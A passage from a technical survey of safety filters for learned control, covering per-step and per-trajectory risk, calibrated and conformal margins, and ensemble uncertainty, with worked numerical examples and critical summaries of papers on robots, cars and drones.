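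### Risk per step and risk per trajectory

The bounds so far assume that the error never exceeds a fixed size. Statistical methods usually give a weaker guarantee, such as a 95% chance that a step is safe. If each step has a 5% chance of a violation, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. To keep the risk over 100 steps at 5%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,950.

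Prediction errors along a trajectory are rarely independent. A learned model is a fixed function, so it makes similar errors in similar states, and consecutive states are usually similar. Some causes of error, such as a heavier load than usual, last for a whole episode. The table shows how the risk changes with the length of time errors persist, assuming that 5% of steps are unsafe on average and that each period of the given length is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

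| Length of each period | Chance of at least one violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 99.4% |
| 10 steps | 40.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.8% |
| 100 steps | 5.0% |

The average number of unsafe steps is five in every row. Persistence concentrates them in fewer trajectories.

Correlation between errors can also make the violations deeper. Suppose that η = 0.1, the constraint is active at every step, and each error is either 0.02 or −0.02. If the sign is random at each step, the errors partly cancel, and h varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.046. If every error is −0.02, h falls toward −0.2. An engineer who assumes independence may therefore overestimate how many trajectories are unsafe and underestimate how deeply the unsafe ones violate the constraint.

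The risk per step can also rise during a trajectory. Taylor and colleagues warn in a 2019 paper that errors can cascade, because each state depends on the ones before it. One error can take the system into a less familiar state, where the next error is larger. A 5% risk measured on logged states may therefore underestimate the risk in states that follow an error.

There are two ways to avoid assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The first is to add up the risks of the individual steps. If each of 100 steps has an overall risk of 0.05%, the risk over the trajectory can't exceed 5%, however the errors are correlated. With a 5% risk per step, the sum is 500%, which is useless as a bound. The second is to test whole trajectories from independently chosen starting states and count how many are unsafe. If all 141 trajectories in a test are safe, the true failure rate could still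 be up to 2.1%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the tested controller and the same distribution of starting states.

### Does the error bound assume the safety it is meant to prove?

The bound h ≥ −δ̄/k requires a limit on the error in every state the system reaches. But those states depend on whether the controller keeps the system safe. The error also depends directly on the controller, because δ contains the executed action. If an engineer measures δ̄ with one controller and then uses the data to build a better one, the measurement does not establish a bound for the new controller.

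*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions and Projection-to-State Safety* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for a two-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones. The robot could not try varied actions without risking damage, so the researchers could not separate the baseline error from the sensitivity error in the data. Instead, they learned δ as a whole for the current controller and used it to build a new controller. Each new controller has a different δ, so they repeated the process.

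On the real robot, two rounds reduced the largest violation from 9.2 cm to 1.9 cm. In a simulation where the limbs had ten times the modeled inertia, the largest violation was initially 2.0 cm, which made the robot miss a stone and fall. Three rounds reduced it to 0.3 cm. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the process converges. In simulation, they also tried adding a fixed worst-case error to the constraint, which kept the robot within its limits but made it bend its torso too far and strike the ground hard.

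The objection is right about bounds measured along a run, including those for the Segway. The theorem still holds, because it requires the limit on δ to hold in all states, not only those the system has visited. An engineer can also remove the dependence on the controller by bounding the error for every action the motors can deliver. Suppose the baseline error is at most 0.05, the sensitivity error is at most 0.1 and actions have a length of at most 2. Then |δ| is at most 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 for any controller. In a run with actions no longer than 0.5, the measured error would have been at most 0.10. With k = 1, the bound on h is −0.25 for every controller, compared with −0.10 for that run.

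It is enough for the error limit to hold throughout the larger set whose safety it is used to prove, since the system would have to leave that set before it could meet a larger error. In the discrete example, a limit of 0.02 is sufficient if it holds wherever h ≥ −0.2, but not if it holds only where h ≥ 0, because the proof also relies on it in states where h is negative.

If the error grows outside the intended safe set, the larger set has to grow too. Suppose the error is at most 0.02 inside the safe set and rises by c for each unit that h falls below zero. The long-run bound becomes −0.02/(η − c). With η = 0.1 and c = 0.05, this is −0.4, twice as far below zero as when the error stays at 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, there is no bound, because the error grows at least as fast as the layer's correction. Estimating c requires data from just outside the safe set, where logs contain few examples.

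He and colleagues require their second condition to hold for every available action at every state in the learned safe set, so it does not depend on the policy. An engineer can then retrain the policy for higher reward without measuring ε again, as long as the filter stays the same. However, checking the error across all these state-action pairs takes far more data than checking it along a single controller's path.

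## Fixed and calibrated margins and their price

An engineer who cannot make the model exact can leave room for its errors. A margin m lowers the limit from C to C − m before the projection, so the layer requires

c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa ≤ C − m.

After a correction, the predicted signal is C − m and the true signal is C − m + e(a_m), where a_m is the new corrected action. The margin therefore prevents a violation exactly when e(a_m) ≤ m.

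### How large the margin has to be

The condition applies to the error at the new action, because the margin changes the action and therefore the error. In the ball example, the corrected action becomes (0.46 − 0.6m, 0.28 − 0.8m). If the true sensitivity is (0.9, 0.8), the error there is 0.3 × (0.46 − 0.6m) = 0.138 − 0.18m. This is at most m when m ≥ 0.138/1.18, or about 0.117. The margin can be smaller than the original violation of 0.138 because it also reduces the first component of the action, whose effect the model underestimates.

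Without curvature, the smallest sufficient margin is

m = e(a*) × ‖ĝ‖² / (gᵀĝ),

where a* is the corrected action without a margin. It can also be larger than the violation. In the earlier example where the signal was 1.2 and the model overestimated the sensitivity by a factor of two, the violation was 0.10, but the margin has to be 0.20, because each unit of predicted reduction delivers only half a unit. If gᵀĝ is negative, no margin helps, and a larger one pushes the true signal higher.

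### What a margin costs

When the layer would have intervened anyway, the margin moves the corrected action by a further (m/‖ĝ‖²)ĝ, a distance of m/‖ĝ‖. Let R be the long-run reward as a function of the current action. To first order, the reward lost is at most

‖∇R‖ × m/‖ĝ‖.

The loss reaches this bound when reward rises fastest in the direction of the limit. With ∇R = (2, 1) and m = 0.117, the bound in the ball example is 0.26 and the first-order loss is 0.23. A margin reduces reward more when the action has little effect on the signal. If ‖ĝ‖ is 0.1, a margin of 0.05 changes the action by 0.5.

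A margin also excludes part of the safe set. Dalal and colleagues set their margins by hand, using 0.1 for the ball, and this reduced the reward little because the targets always appeared at least 0.2 from a wall. The ball's reward at each step was 1 − 10 × (distance to target)², or zero if that was negative. If a target had been on the wall, a ball kept 0.1 away could have earned at most 0.9 per step.

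*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for limits on expected long-run cost. A larger margin reduces violations but increases the reward lost relative to the best policy, so the paper's algorithm shrinks the margin as it learns.

### Why one constant does not fit every state

Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the 90% of states that the log covers well and 0.2 in the other 10%. A constant margin of 0.025 keeps the overall risk of a violation at a corrected action to about 5%, but the risk is 0.6% in the well-covered states and 45% in the others. Keeping the risk at 5% in each group would require margins of 0.016 and 0.33, so the constant margin is far too small in the poorly covered states, even though it is larger than necessary in most states.

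The overall risk also depends on how often the system visits familiar and unfamiliar states. If a trained policy spends half its time in unfamiliar states, the same margin gives a risk of 23%. Varying the margin by state requires a measure of unfamiliarity, such as disagreement between several models.

### Worst-case and Gaussian margins

One way to choose m is to bound the largest possible error using smoothness constants (limits on how fast a function can change), as Liu and colleagues do. In the earlier example, their bound reached 0.51 at a distance of 0.5 from the data. A margin that large exceeds the ball's headroom of 0.5, so the layer would make the ball back away from the wall. Dalal and colleagues point out that a neural network may not have a reasonable smoothness constant.

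A worst-case margin also has to cover actions that the layer will not choose. If the error in ĝ has length at most 0.3 and each component of the action lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible error is 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42. With this margin and a true sensitivity of (0.9, 0.8), the ball's next signal would be 0.64, which leaves most of the headroom unused. A margin of 0.117 would have been enough. (Robust projection reduces this waste by letting the allowance depend on the action.)

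*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothness constant to convert an error in the predicted state into a margin. The filter corrects the acceleration and braking of a simulated car following another. The gap must be at least 3 meters plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, so the headroom is the gap minus 3 minus 1.5 times the speed. An error of size q in the predicted gap and speed can change this headroom by at most √(1 + 1.5²) × q ≈ 1.80q.

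If an engineer accepts a small risk, the margin can be a quantile of the error distribution, the value that the error stays below with a chosen probability. For a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.05, a 5% risk in one step requires m = 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.082. For a 5% risk over 100 steps, the union bound, which adds up the risks as before, allows 0.05% per step, so the margin must be m = 3.29 × 0.05 ≈ 0.165.

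Doubling the margin thus cuts the risk per step a hundredfold, but only because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose the errors have the same σ but follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails. The margin of 0.165 then leaves a risk of about 0.5% per step, ten times the intended risk, and reaching 0.05% would take a margin of 0.37. An engineer would need thousands of measured errors to tell the two distributions apart that far into the tail.

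### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction avoids assuming a particular distribution. The engineer keeps n transitions out of training, computes the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

α is the accepted risk, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 errors and α = 0.1, k is 18, so the margin is the second-largest error. Zhou and colleagues used 500 transitions and α = 0.1, which gave k = 451 and an error of 0.092. Their own conversion then calls for a margin of 1.80 × 0.092 ≈ 0.166, but their standard settings use 0.092, so the proof does not cover those settings.

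The method works if the new error is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank, so it exceeds the k-th smallest held-out error with probability at most α. This holds for any model, but a less accurate one gets a larger margin.

The guarantee is an average over held-out samples and new transitions, so it allows the outcome in the example above, where the risk is 0.6% in familiar states and 45% in unfamiliar ones. A finite margin also requires enough data that k does not exceed n. For a risk of 0.05% per step, n must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 transitions, the margin is the largest error among them, and with fewer it is infinite.

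*JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planner for robots, calibrates its margin on whole trajectories instead of adding up the risks of separate steps. It finds the largest normalized prediction error in each held-out trajectory and uses a quantile of these maxima to set the margin. With probability 1 − α, the margin covers the errors at every step of a new trajectory. A 5% risk level requires at least 19 held-out trajectories, and the margin can be smaller than under the union bound if errors persist from step to step. The held-out trajectories must still be exchangeable with the new one.

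### Coverage at the actions the layer chooses

Held-out errors, like the training loss, usually come from logged actions rather than corrected ones. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, using optimization problems with learned constraints, such as choosing pipes that keep the pressure in a water network high enough. A conformal margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimizer returned.

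They also prove that coverage of random inputs does not limit the risk at the decisions an optimizer chooses. In their example, two numbers u and v between 0 and 1 must satisfy u + v ≤ 1, but the model ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1. Its error equals u, so a margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random points and restricts v to at most 0.1. An optimizer that maximizes u + v picks (1, 0.1), which violates the constraint by 0.1. One that maximizes v − u picks (0, 0.1), which is safe. The violation rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the objective. In a safety layer, the policy's proposals play a similar role, because they determine where on the boundary of the permitted set the corrected action lands.

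A common remedy for shifted data is to give more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new ones, using the ratio of the two datasets' probability densities. Thind and colleagues show that this fails when the constraint is active. The chosen decisions then lie exactly on the boundary of the permitted set, and random inputs land on that boundary with probability zero, so the ratio does not exist.

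Their alternative checks the optimizer's own decisions on a sample of problems and certifies a margin only if violations are rare enough. With a chosen confidence, every certified margin keeps the violation rate below its target on new problems from the same distribution. At equal cost, their correction had no more violations than the competing methods in 57 of 62 comparisons. The equivalent for a safety layer would be to run it in a simulator and measure the errors at the actions it executes.

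### When the policy changes

Calibrating on executed actions is difficult because the margin changes those actions. In the ball example, adding a margin of 0.117 lowered the error from 0.138 to 0.117. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this circular dependence, in which new uncertainty bounds change the trajectories, which change the errors used to set the bounds.

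Policy updates also change the errors, so errors measured under the old policy are no longer exchangeable with errors under the new one. Zhou and colleagues show that if the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two error distributions, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the guarantee falls from 90% to 60%. They do not estimate ε for their car.

Two related methods add an allowance for the next update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calibrate a threshold q under the current policy and use q + M for the next one, where M bounds how much the update can raise the errors. If q is 0.08 and M is 0.03, the next policy runs with a margin of 0.11 until new data provide a new estimate. The guarantee depends on M being a valid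 bound, and a large policy update needs a large M.

Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the margin after every step. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which raises the margin, and each success raises α_t by 0.005.

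The long-run share of misses approaches α even if the policy or the system changes. With α₁ = 0.1, the proven bound allows misses in up to 29% of the first 100 steps and 11.9% of the first 1,000. The bound does not cap the risk at any particular step, so the misses could all occur near the limit, where they do the most harm. The rule also reacts only after a miss.

### The robust Koopman barrier filter

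Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, combine a learned model, a barrier rule and a calibrated margin. The Koopman approach adds nonlinear functions of the state to the list of state variables, so that the longer list z changes almost linearly:

z′ ≈ Az + Ba.

Here z contains the original variables and 32 bump-shaped functions centered on typical states. Regression on 10,000 random transitions gives the matrices A and B. The added functions capture nonlinearity in the state, but the prediction is still a straight-line function of the action.

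The barrier function is h = cᵀz + d. For a cart whose position p must stay below p_max, for example, h is p_max − p. The filter finds the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

h(Az + Ba) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ.

The margin ρ comes from the residual r = z′ − (Az + Ba), which is the model's error in predicting the next state. Only its component along the constraint, cᵀr, affects h. If the model misses a bump function by 0.3 and the cart's position by 0.001, only the 0.001 counts. Kushwaha and Biron set ρ to the 95th percentile of |cᵀr| over 2,000 held-out transitions. The absolute value makes the margin somewhat larger than necessary, because it includes errors in the safe direction. For normal errors with σ = 0.05, the margin is 0.098 instead of 0.082.

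If |cᵀr| never exceeds ρ and an action always satisfies the constraint, h never becomes negative. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that the first condition is uncertain, because their held-out data come from random actions and the policy changes during training. They also calculate that limiting the total risk to 2% over 1,000 steps and two constraints would, by the union bound, allow a risk of 0.001% per step and constraint. 2,000 transitions are too few for that, so the conformal margin is infinite. They write that this makes the constraint trivially satisfied, but by their formula no action could satisfy it.

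Motor limits can make the second condition impossible to satisfy. The filter therefore adds a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, which lets the predicted h fall short of the requirement by ξ, and adds the penalty 10,000ξ² to the objective. The filter then always returns an action, but the guarantee weakens to h(z′) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) − ξ.

This penalty allows some slack even when an action could satisfy the strict constraint. When one constraint is active and no motor limit interferes, slack replaces a share 1/(1 + 20,000‖Bᵀc‖²) of the required correction, where Bᵀc is the sensitivity of h to the action. This share is negligible if the sensitivity has length 1. The paper gives a length of 0.0022 for its quadrotor, which makes the share 91%. If the code follows the published formula, the filter makes only about 9% of the required correction.

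The table compares the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without a filter. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Margin ρ | Unsafe steps, filter | Unsafe steps, SAC | Return, filter | Return, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 0% | 23.0% | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 0% | 35.0% | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 195.5 | 196.0 |
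| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 170.6 | 195.8 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% | 77.8% | 2,607 | 3,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.9% | 2,290 | 7,741 |

No run used the filter with ρ = 0, so the experiment does not isolate the margin's effect. On the cart-pole, the margin was less than a millimeter and the limits were 20 centimeters from the center, so the margin can hardly explain the improvement. The filter itself and a training penalty on proposals that break the constraint are more likely causes.

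The zero violation counts for the cart-pole also need checking. In the balancing task, the average safety cost was 9.6 per episode both with and without the filter. The paper reports a minimum h of about 1.94, but h cannot exceed 0.4 while the cart is within its limits. One possible explanation is that the filter's violations were counted against a wider limit.

The filter failed on the two walking robots, where the margin was large because contact with the ground makes the motion hard to predict. At the Walker's lowest value, h = −7.81, the constraint with η = 0.9 requires a predicted h of at least −0.08, which is almost a full recovery in one step. No action is likely to achieve that, whereas Kushwaha and Biron argue that any action satisfies the constraint when h is far below zero, because its right-hand side becomes negative. The slack probably covered most of the required increase in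 h, which fits the high slack rates they report.

The filter still reduced the return by 31% on the Walker and 70% on the HalfCheetah, partly because of the training penalty. On the Walker, a method that adjusts a penalty on total cost during training achieved a return of 2,801 with only 3.3% of steps unsafe.

### Experiments that vary the margin

Zhou and colleagues did isolate the effect of the margin. They tested 12 fixed driving policies in 2,400 episodes while varying the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the motor. The filter projected each action onto the set of actions that all eight models of the car predicted to be safe. With no margin, 1,993 episodes were safe. With the calibrated margin of 0.092, or about 9 centimeters of gap, 2,102 were safe, an increase of 4.5 percentage points.

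Their main comparison includes a larger margin and a filter with a barrier rule:

| Filter | Margin | Safe episodes out of 2,400 | Average correction | Jerk, 95th percentile (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated margin | 0.092 | 2,133 | 0.0172 | 3.13 |
| Adaptive margin | at least 0.092 | 2,262 | 0.0183 | 3.24 |
| Large fixed margin | 0.45 | 2,287 | 0.0188 | 3.36 |
| Barrier rule, eight models | 0 | 2,375 | 0.0179 | 3.03 |

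The larger margin came with more safe episodes, but also with slightly larger corrections and a rougher ride. The barrier rule was safer and smoother than all three, although it had no margin. It lets each step use at most a fifth of the headroom, so the car starts to brake earlier. This suggests that many of the remaining violations came from braking too late, which a few centimeters of margin cannot prevent.

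Adaptive margins were not clearly better than a well-chosen fixed margin. In a separate test of 180 episodes, a fixed margin tuned on other data kept 162 safe, while three adaptive versions kept 156 to 158 safe. This difference could be due to chance. Raising the coverage of two adaptive versions from about 84% to over 90% did not change how many episodes were safe.

A margin had a much larger effect in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, which tested a barrier filter with learned dynamics in 100 training runs per task. A run counted as safe only if h stayed positive throughout training. An adaptive conformal margin raised the share of safe runs from 19% to 100% on a cart-pole and from 0% to 98% on a quadrotor. Without the margin, the lowest h averaged −0.013 on the cart-pole and −0.029 on the quadrotor. The violations were therefore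 frequent but small, and a small margin could remove them. The paper claims a safety probability for each step, although adaptive methods guarantee only a long-run average. Its reward comparison covers only versions without the safety constraint, so it does not show how the margin affected reward.

Huriot and colleagues did measure the effect on the task, with a filter that switches to a learned backup policy instead of projecting the action. A simulated car had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible among obstacles. They averaged 25 runs for each setting:

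| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

A smaller α means a larger margin, and the number of unsafe steps fell steadily as α decreased. Most of the drop in goals reached came from adding a filter at all, which reduced them by about 80%. Decreasing α further had little effect on the number of goals, which did not fall consistently (it was 1.20 at α = 0.2). However, a step counted as unsafe when the learned safety score was negative, not when the car hit something. The filter uses the same score to decide when to switch, so an error in the score could cause both the filter and the evaluation to miss a real collision.

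## Ensembles: what their disagreement catches, misses and costs

Engineers often use an ensemble, several models trained on the same task, to estimate how unfamiliar a state is. The models have to make similar predictions where the log has plenty of data but can differ elsewhere, so engineers use the spread of the predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty.

### How to train an ensemble

Each member starts from different random weights and may also train on a different random sample of the log. The members usually have the same inputs, number of neurons and training loss.

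In a probabilistic ensemble, each member predicts both a mean m and a variance σ² for the next state. For a single state variable x, training minimizes the average of

(x′ − m)²/σ² + log σ².

The first term penalizes errors more heavily when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes large variances. For a given set of mean predictions, the best constant σ² equals their mean squared error. The variance therefore estimates the random noise in the system, while the spread of the members' means estimates the uncertainty from a lack of data.

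### One constraint per member, or the mean plus a multiple of the spread

A safety layer can require the action to satisfy the constraint of every member:

c̄(s) + ĝᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ C for i = 1, …, M.

In the ball example, the signal is 0.5, the limit is 1 and the policy proposes (1, 1). Suppose that three members have the sensitivities (0.6, 0.8), (0.9, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.8). The second member predicts the largest rise, so the layer can start with its constraint:

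- Predicted excess: 0.5 + 1.7 − 1 = 1.2
- Squared length of the sensitivity: 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45
- Corrected action: (1, 1) − (1.2/1.45) × (0.9, 0.8) = (0.255, 0.338)
- Next signals predicted by the three members: 0.923, 1.000 and 0.847

All three predictions are within the limit, so this is the closest action that satisfies every member's constraint. Only the second member's constraint is active. The table compares this action with the one the layer returned using only the first model.

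| True sensitivity | Next signal, single model's action (0.46, 0.28) | Next signal, ensemble's action (0.255, 0.338) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.000 | 0.923 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1.138 | 1.000 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.862 | 0.847 |
| (0.6, 1.1) | 1.084 | 1.025 |

The ensemble prevents the violation in the second row. It would also prevent a violation whenever the true sensitivity is a weighted average of the members' sensitivities, because the signal is linear in the sensitivity. The true sensitivity in the last row is not such an average. All three members have the same second component, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about that component.

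The ensemble needs a correction of length 0.997 instead of 0.9. A fixed margin of 0.117 gives the same protection against the sensitivity (0.9, 0.8) but needs a correction of length 1.017. The ensemble's correction is slightly shorter because it cuts the first component of the action more than the fixed margin does and the second component less, and the members disagree only about the first.

The one-line projection formula does not always satisfy every member of an ensemble. If the policy proposes (0.3, 1), the closest action that satisfies all three members is (0, 0.625), where each predicts a signal of exactly 1. The rule of Dalal and colleagues, which applies only the largest correction, would correct for the third member and choose (0.14, 0.57), where the second member predicts a signal of 1.08, above the limit of 1.

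The other common method adds κ times the standard deviation of the members' predictions to their mean. In this example, the mean sensitivity is (0.6, 0.8) and the standard deviation of the three predictions is 0.3|a₁|, where a₁ is the first component of the action. With κ = 1 and a positive a₁, the constraint matches the second member's, so the layer chooses the same action. With κ = 2, it chooses (0.135, 0.423), which is safe as long as the first component of the true sensitivity is at most 1.2.

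An engineer can adjust κ without training more models. With one constraint per member, caution depends on the number of members. If the members' predictions for an action are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of five averages 1.16σ above the mean, and the highest of ten averages 1.54σ above it.

### An error that disagreement reveals

In the earlier example with two heaters, the logged data determined only that the two sensitivities add up to 1.4, and a single model with the estimate (1, 0.4) approved an unsafe action. Suppose an ensemble also contains members with the estimates (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 1). All members predict the same rise for the proposal (1, 1), but they disagree about actions that treat the heaters differently. The closest action to the proposal that satisfies the constraint under every member's estimate is (0.357, 0.357), which keeps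 the heaters equal, as in the log. It raises the temperature by exactly 0.5, which reaches the limit without exceeding it.

This result depends on the members learning different weights. Gradient descent on a linear model, started from weights near zero, finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is (0.7, 0.7). If every member starts near zero, they all learn this vector and agree. For the proposal (0, 1), the layer then outputs (−0.143, 0.857), and the temperature exceeds the limit by 0.1.

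### Errors that all members share

After a correction, the highest prediction in the ensemble equals the limit. The true signal therefore exceeds the limit exactly when every member underpredicts it. How often this happens depends on how much of the error the members share.

The table assumes that errors are normally distributed with mean zero and that the action is chosen without regard to the predictions. A policy that selects for underestimates would therefore do worse.

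| Members | Chance that all underpredict, independent errors | Half of the error variance shared | Entire error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |

In the middle column, the chance is 1/(M + 1), so going from five members to ten cuts it by slightly less than half, from 1/6 to 1/11. In the last column, extra members only add computing time.

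Linear members of an ensemble all share the same linearization error. In the earlier example with a curvature of 1, every linear member learns the true sensitivity from a long log that contains opposite actions equally often. The ensemble then has no spread, and it exceeds the limit by 0.145, just as a single model does. A longer log makes the members agree more closely but doesn't reduce this error. Members that all lack a drift term also share the coasting error.

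Networks that are nonlinear in the action can represent curvature, but they may still agree far from the data. Tanh units, a common type of neuron, have outputs between −1 and 1 that level off for large inputs. A network of these units approaches a constant as the state moves away from the logged data in a given direction. The disagreement between members then levels off too, while the true error can keep growing.

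Latent models add another source of shared bias. These models compress sensor readings into a short description of the state and predict from that. If all members use the same compression, and it discards the difference between a loaded vehicle and an empty one, they can all predict the same average braking distance, so their agreement doesn't measure the error for the loaded vehicle. Disagreement alone therefore can't establish the bound on latent prediction error that Lutkus and colleagues need for their guarantee.

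Probabilistic members can partly detect a shared bias, because errors they cannot fit raise the predicted variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the members also make errors of 0.05 in either direction, which they cannot predict from their inputs. They will learn a standard deviation of about 0.051. A filter that allows for this variance becomes more cautious, but it treats the model's error as noise. This matters for filters that judge certainty by comparing disagreement with noise.

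### Planning filters and ensemble safety certification

The one-step layer checks whether the next signal will stay within the limit. A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead, and its plan must end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. The filter executes only the first action and then plans again.

Planning ahead addresses the problem of the coasting spaceship, which stayed within its limit until it was too late to brake. Suppose the terminal set contains only states in which the ship is at rest. Full braking slows the ship by 0.1 per step, so a filter that plans five steps ahead would limit its speed to about 0.5. A longer horizon permits higher speeds, but errors can accumulate over the plan, so the filter has to allow for a widening range of future states. Searching for a plan also takes much longer than a single projection.

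*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of planning with an ensemble of five probabilistic networks. For each member, the filter predicts a tube, a sequence of ellipsoids meant to contain the future states. Every ellipsoid in every tube must stay within the limits, and every tube must end in the terminal set. This extends the approach of one constraint per member to multiple steps. If the filter finds no solution, it continues with the previous plan.

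The safety argument holds only if the real trajectory lies inside the members' tubes or between them. Gronauer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because the model is accurate only where it has data. To keep exploration gradual, they start from 8,000 transitions collected by a safe but low-performing controller and enlarge the terminal set as the filter succeeds in new states.

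They tested the filter on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, with five random seeds each. It had significantly fewer violations during training than the other safe learning methods, except that the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues did about as well on the drone. Its rewards were somewhat lower than those of the best-performing alternative. Adding a physics model whose parameters were off by 20% cut violations roughly tenfold, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone. A rough physical model can correct errors that all the learned ensemble members would otherwise share.

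On the pendulum, larger ensembles had fewer violations on average in a comparison of one, three and five members across 54 configurations. They were also more conservative, because a single inaccurate member can rule out safe actions. The filter failed to find a solution in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in about 39% of steps in the worst case on the arm.

On the pendulum, computing time per action rose from 89 milliseconds with one ensemble member to 872 with five and 1,943 with ten. Network size had an even larger effect. In a separate measurement with five members, widening each hidden layer from 20 neurons to 100 raised the time from 0.6 to 26 seconds. Gronauer and colleagues therefore used at most 20 neurons per layer. This limit also reduces safety, because small networks are more likely to share errors caused by their limited capacity.

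### The Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter

The filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, discussed earlier as a protection against model exploitation, instead combines the five members into one prediction and plans with a single tube. The tube allows only for random noise, and a separate certainty constraint limits disagreement among the members.

The tube represents the reachable set, every state the system could reach under the planned actions and bounded noise. At each step, the filter stretches or shrinks the current ellipsoid according to the linearized dynamics and adds the predicted noise. The full version also adds a bound on the linearization error. With no stretching or shrinking and a noise standard deviation of 0.01 per step, the standard deviation after nine steps is 0.03.

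For one state variable, the certainty measure is

σ²/(σ² + d²),

where σ² is the predicted noise variance and d² is the variance of the members' means. The filter averages this ratio over the state variables and requires it to exceed a threshold. If σ is 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 allows a disagreement d of up to 0.0033, and a threshold of 0.7 allows 0.0065.

The measure's form creates two weaknesses. The permitted disagreement grows with the predicted noise, regardless of how much headroom is left. If a shared bias raises the predicted σ from 0.01 to 0.051, the threshold of 0.9 allows a disagreement of 0.017, five times as much as before. Averaging can also hide a problem in one variable. The drone has 12 state variables, so the average could be 11/12, or 0.917, and pass the drone's threshold of 0.9 even with total model uncertainty about the roll angle and none about the other variables.

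Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the full version's tube contains all reachable states. They assume that the model's bias is negligible wherever its members agree sufficiently, and expect this to hold if the networks have enough capacity. Errors shared by the members violate this assumption. In a cart-pole test, 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted tube. The test used ample data, known bounds on the noise and curvature, and networks with 64 neurons per layer, compared with only 16 in the filtering experiments. The result supports the method for calculating the tube, but does not show whether disagreement would reveal an inaccurate model.

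Those experiments also simplified the method in ways that remove its formal guarantee:

- The tube leaves out the linearization error and has no feedback controller to keep the system close to the plan.
- Only the center of the tube has to satisfy the certainty constraint.
- The filter may break its constraints at a high penalty.
- If it repeatedly finds no solution and the previous plan runs out, it executes the policy's proposal unchanged.

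The size of the tube also varied between tasks, with ellipsoids covering 70% of the predicted noise distribution for the pendulum, 95% for the cart-pole and 40% for the drone. The drone's low figure is less worrying because it applies to all 12 variables jointly. For a limit on any one of them, the tube leaves a margin of 3.2 standard deviations. The pendulum's margin is only 1.55, which a normally distributed error would exceed 6% of the time.

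The pendulum had to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles. The cart-pole had to move one meter while keeping its pole within 24 degrees of vertical, and the drone had to climb half a meter while tilting no more than 10 degrees. The older filter in the comparison, by Gronauer and colleagues, had more violations at a similar return. Two learning algorithms without a filter also earned similar returns.

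The table gives other results from the comparison. The ranges for changed actions and computing time show the lowest and highest values across eight random seeds. The older filter's horizons are those Gronauer and colleagues considered for each task.

| Task and filter | Steps planned ahead | Training steps without a solution | Actions changed in evaluation | Seconds per action in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
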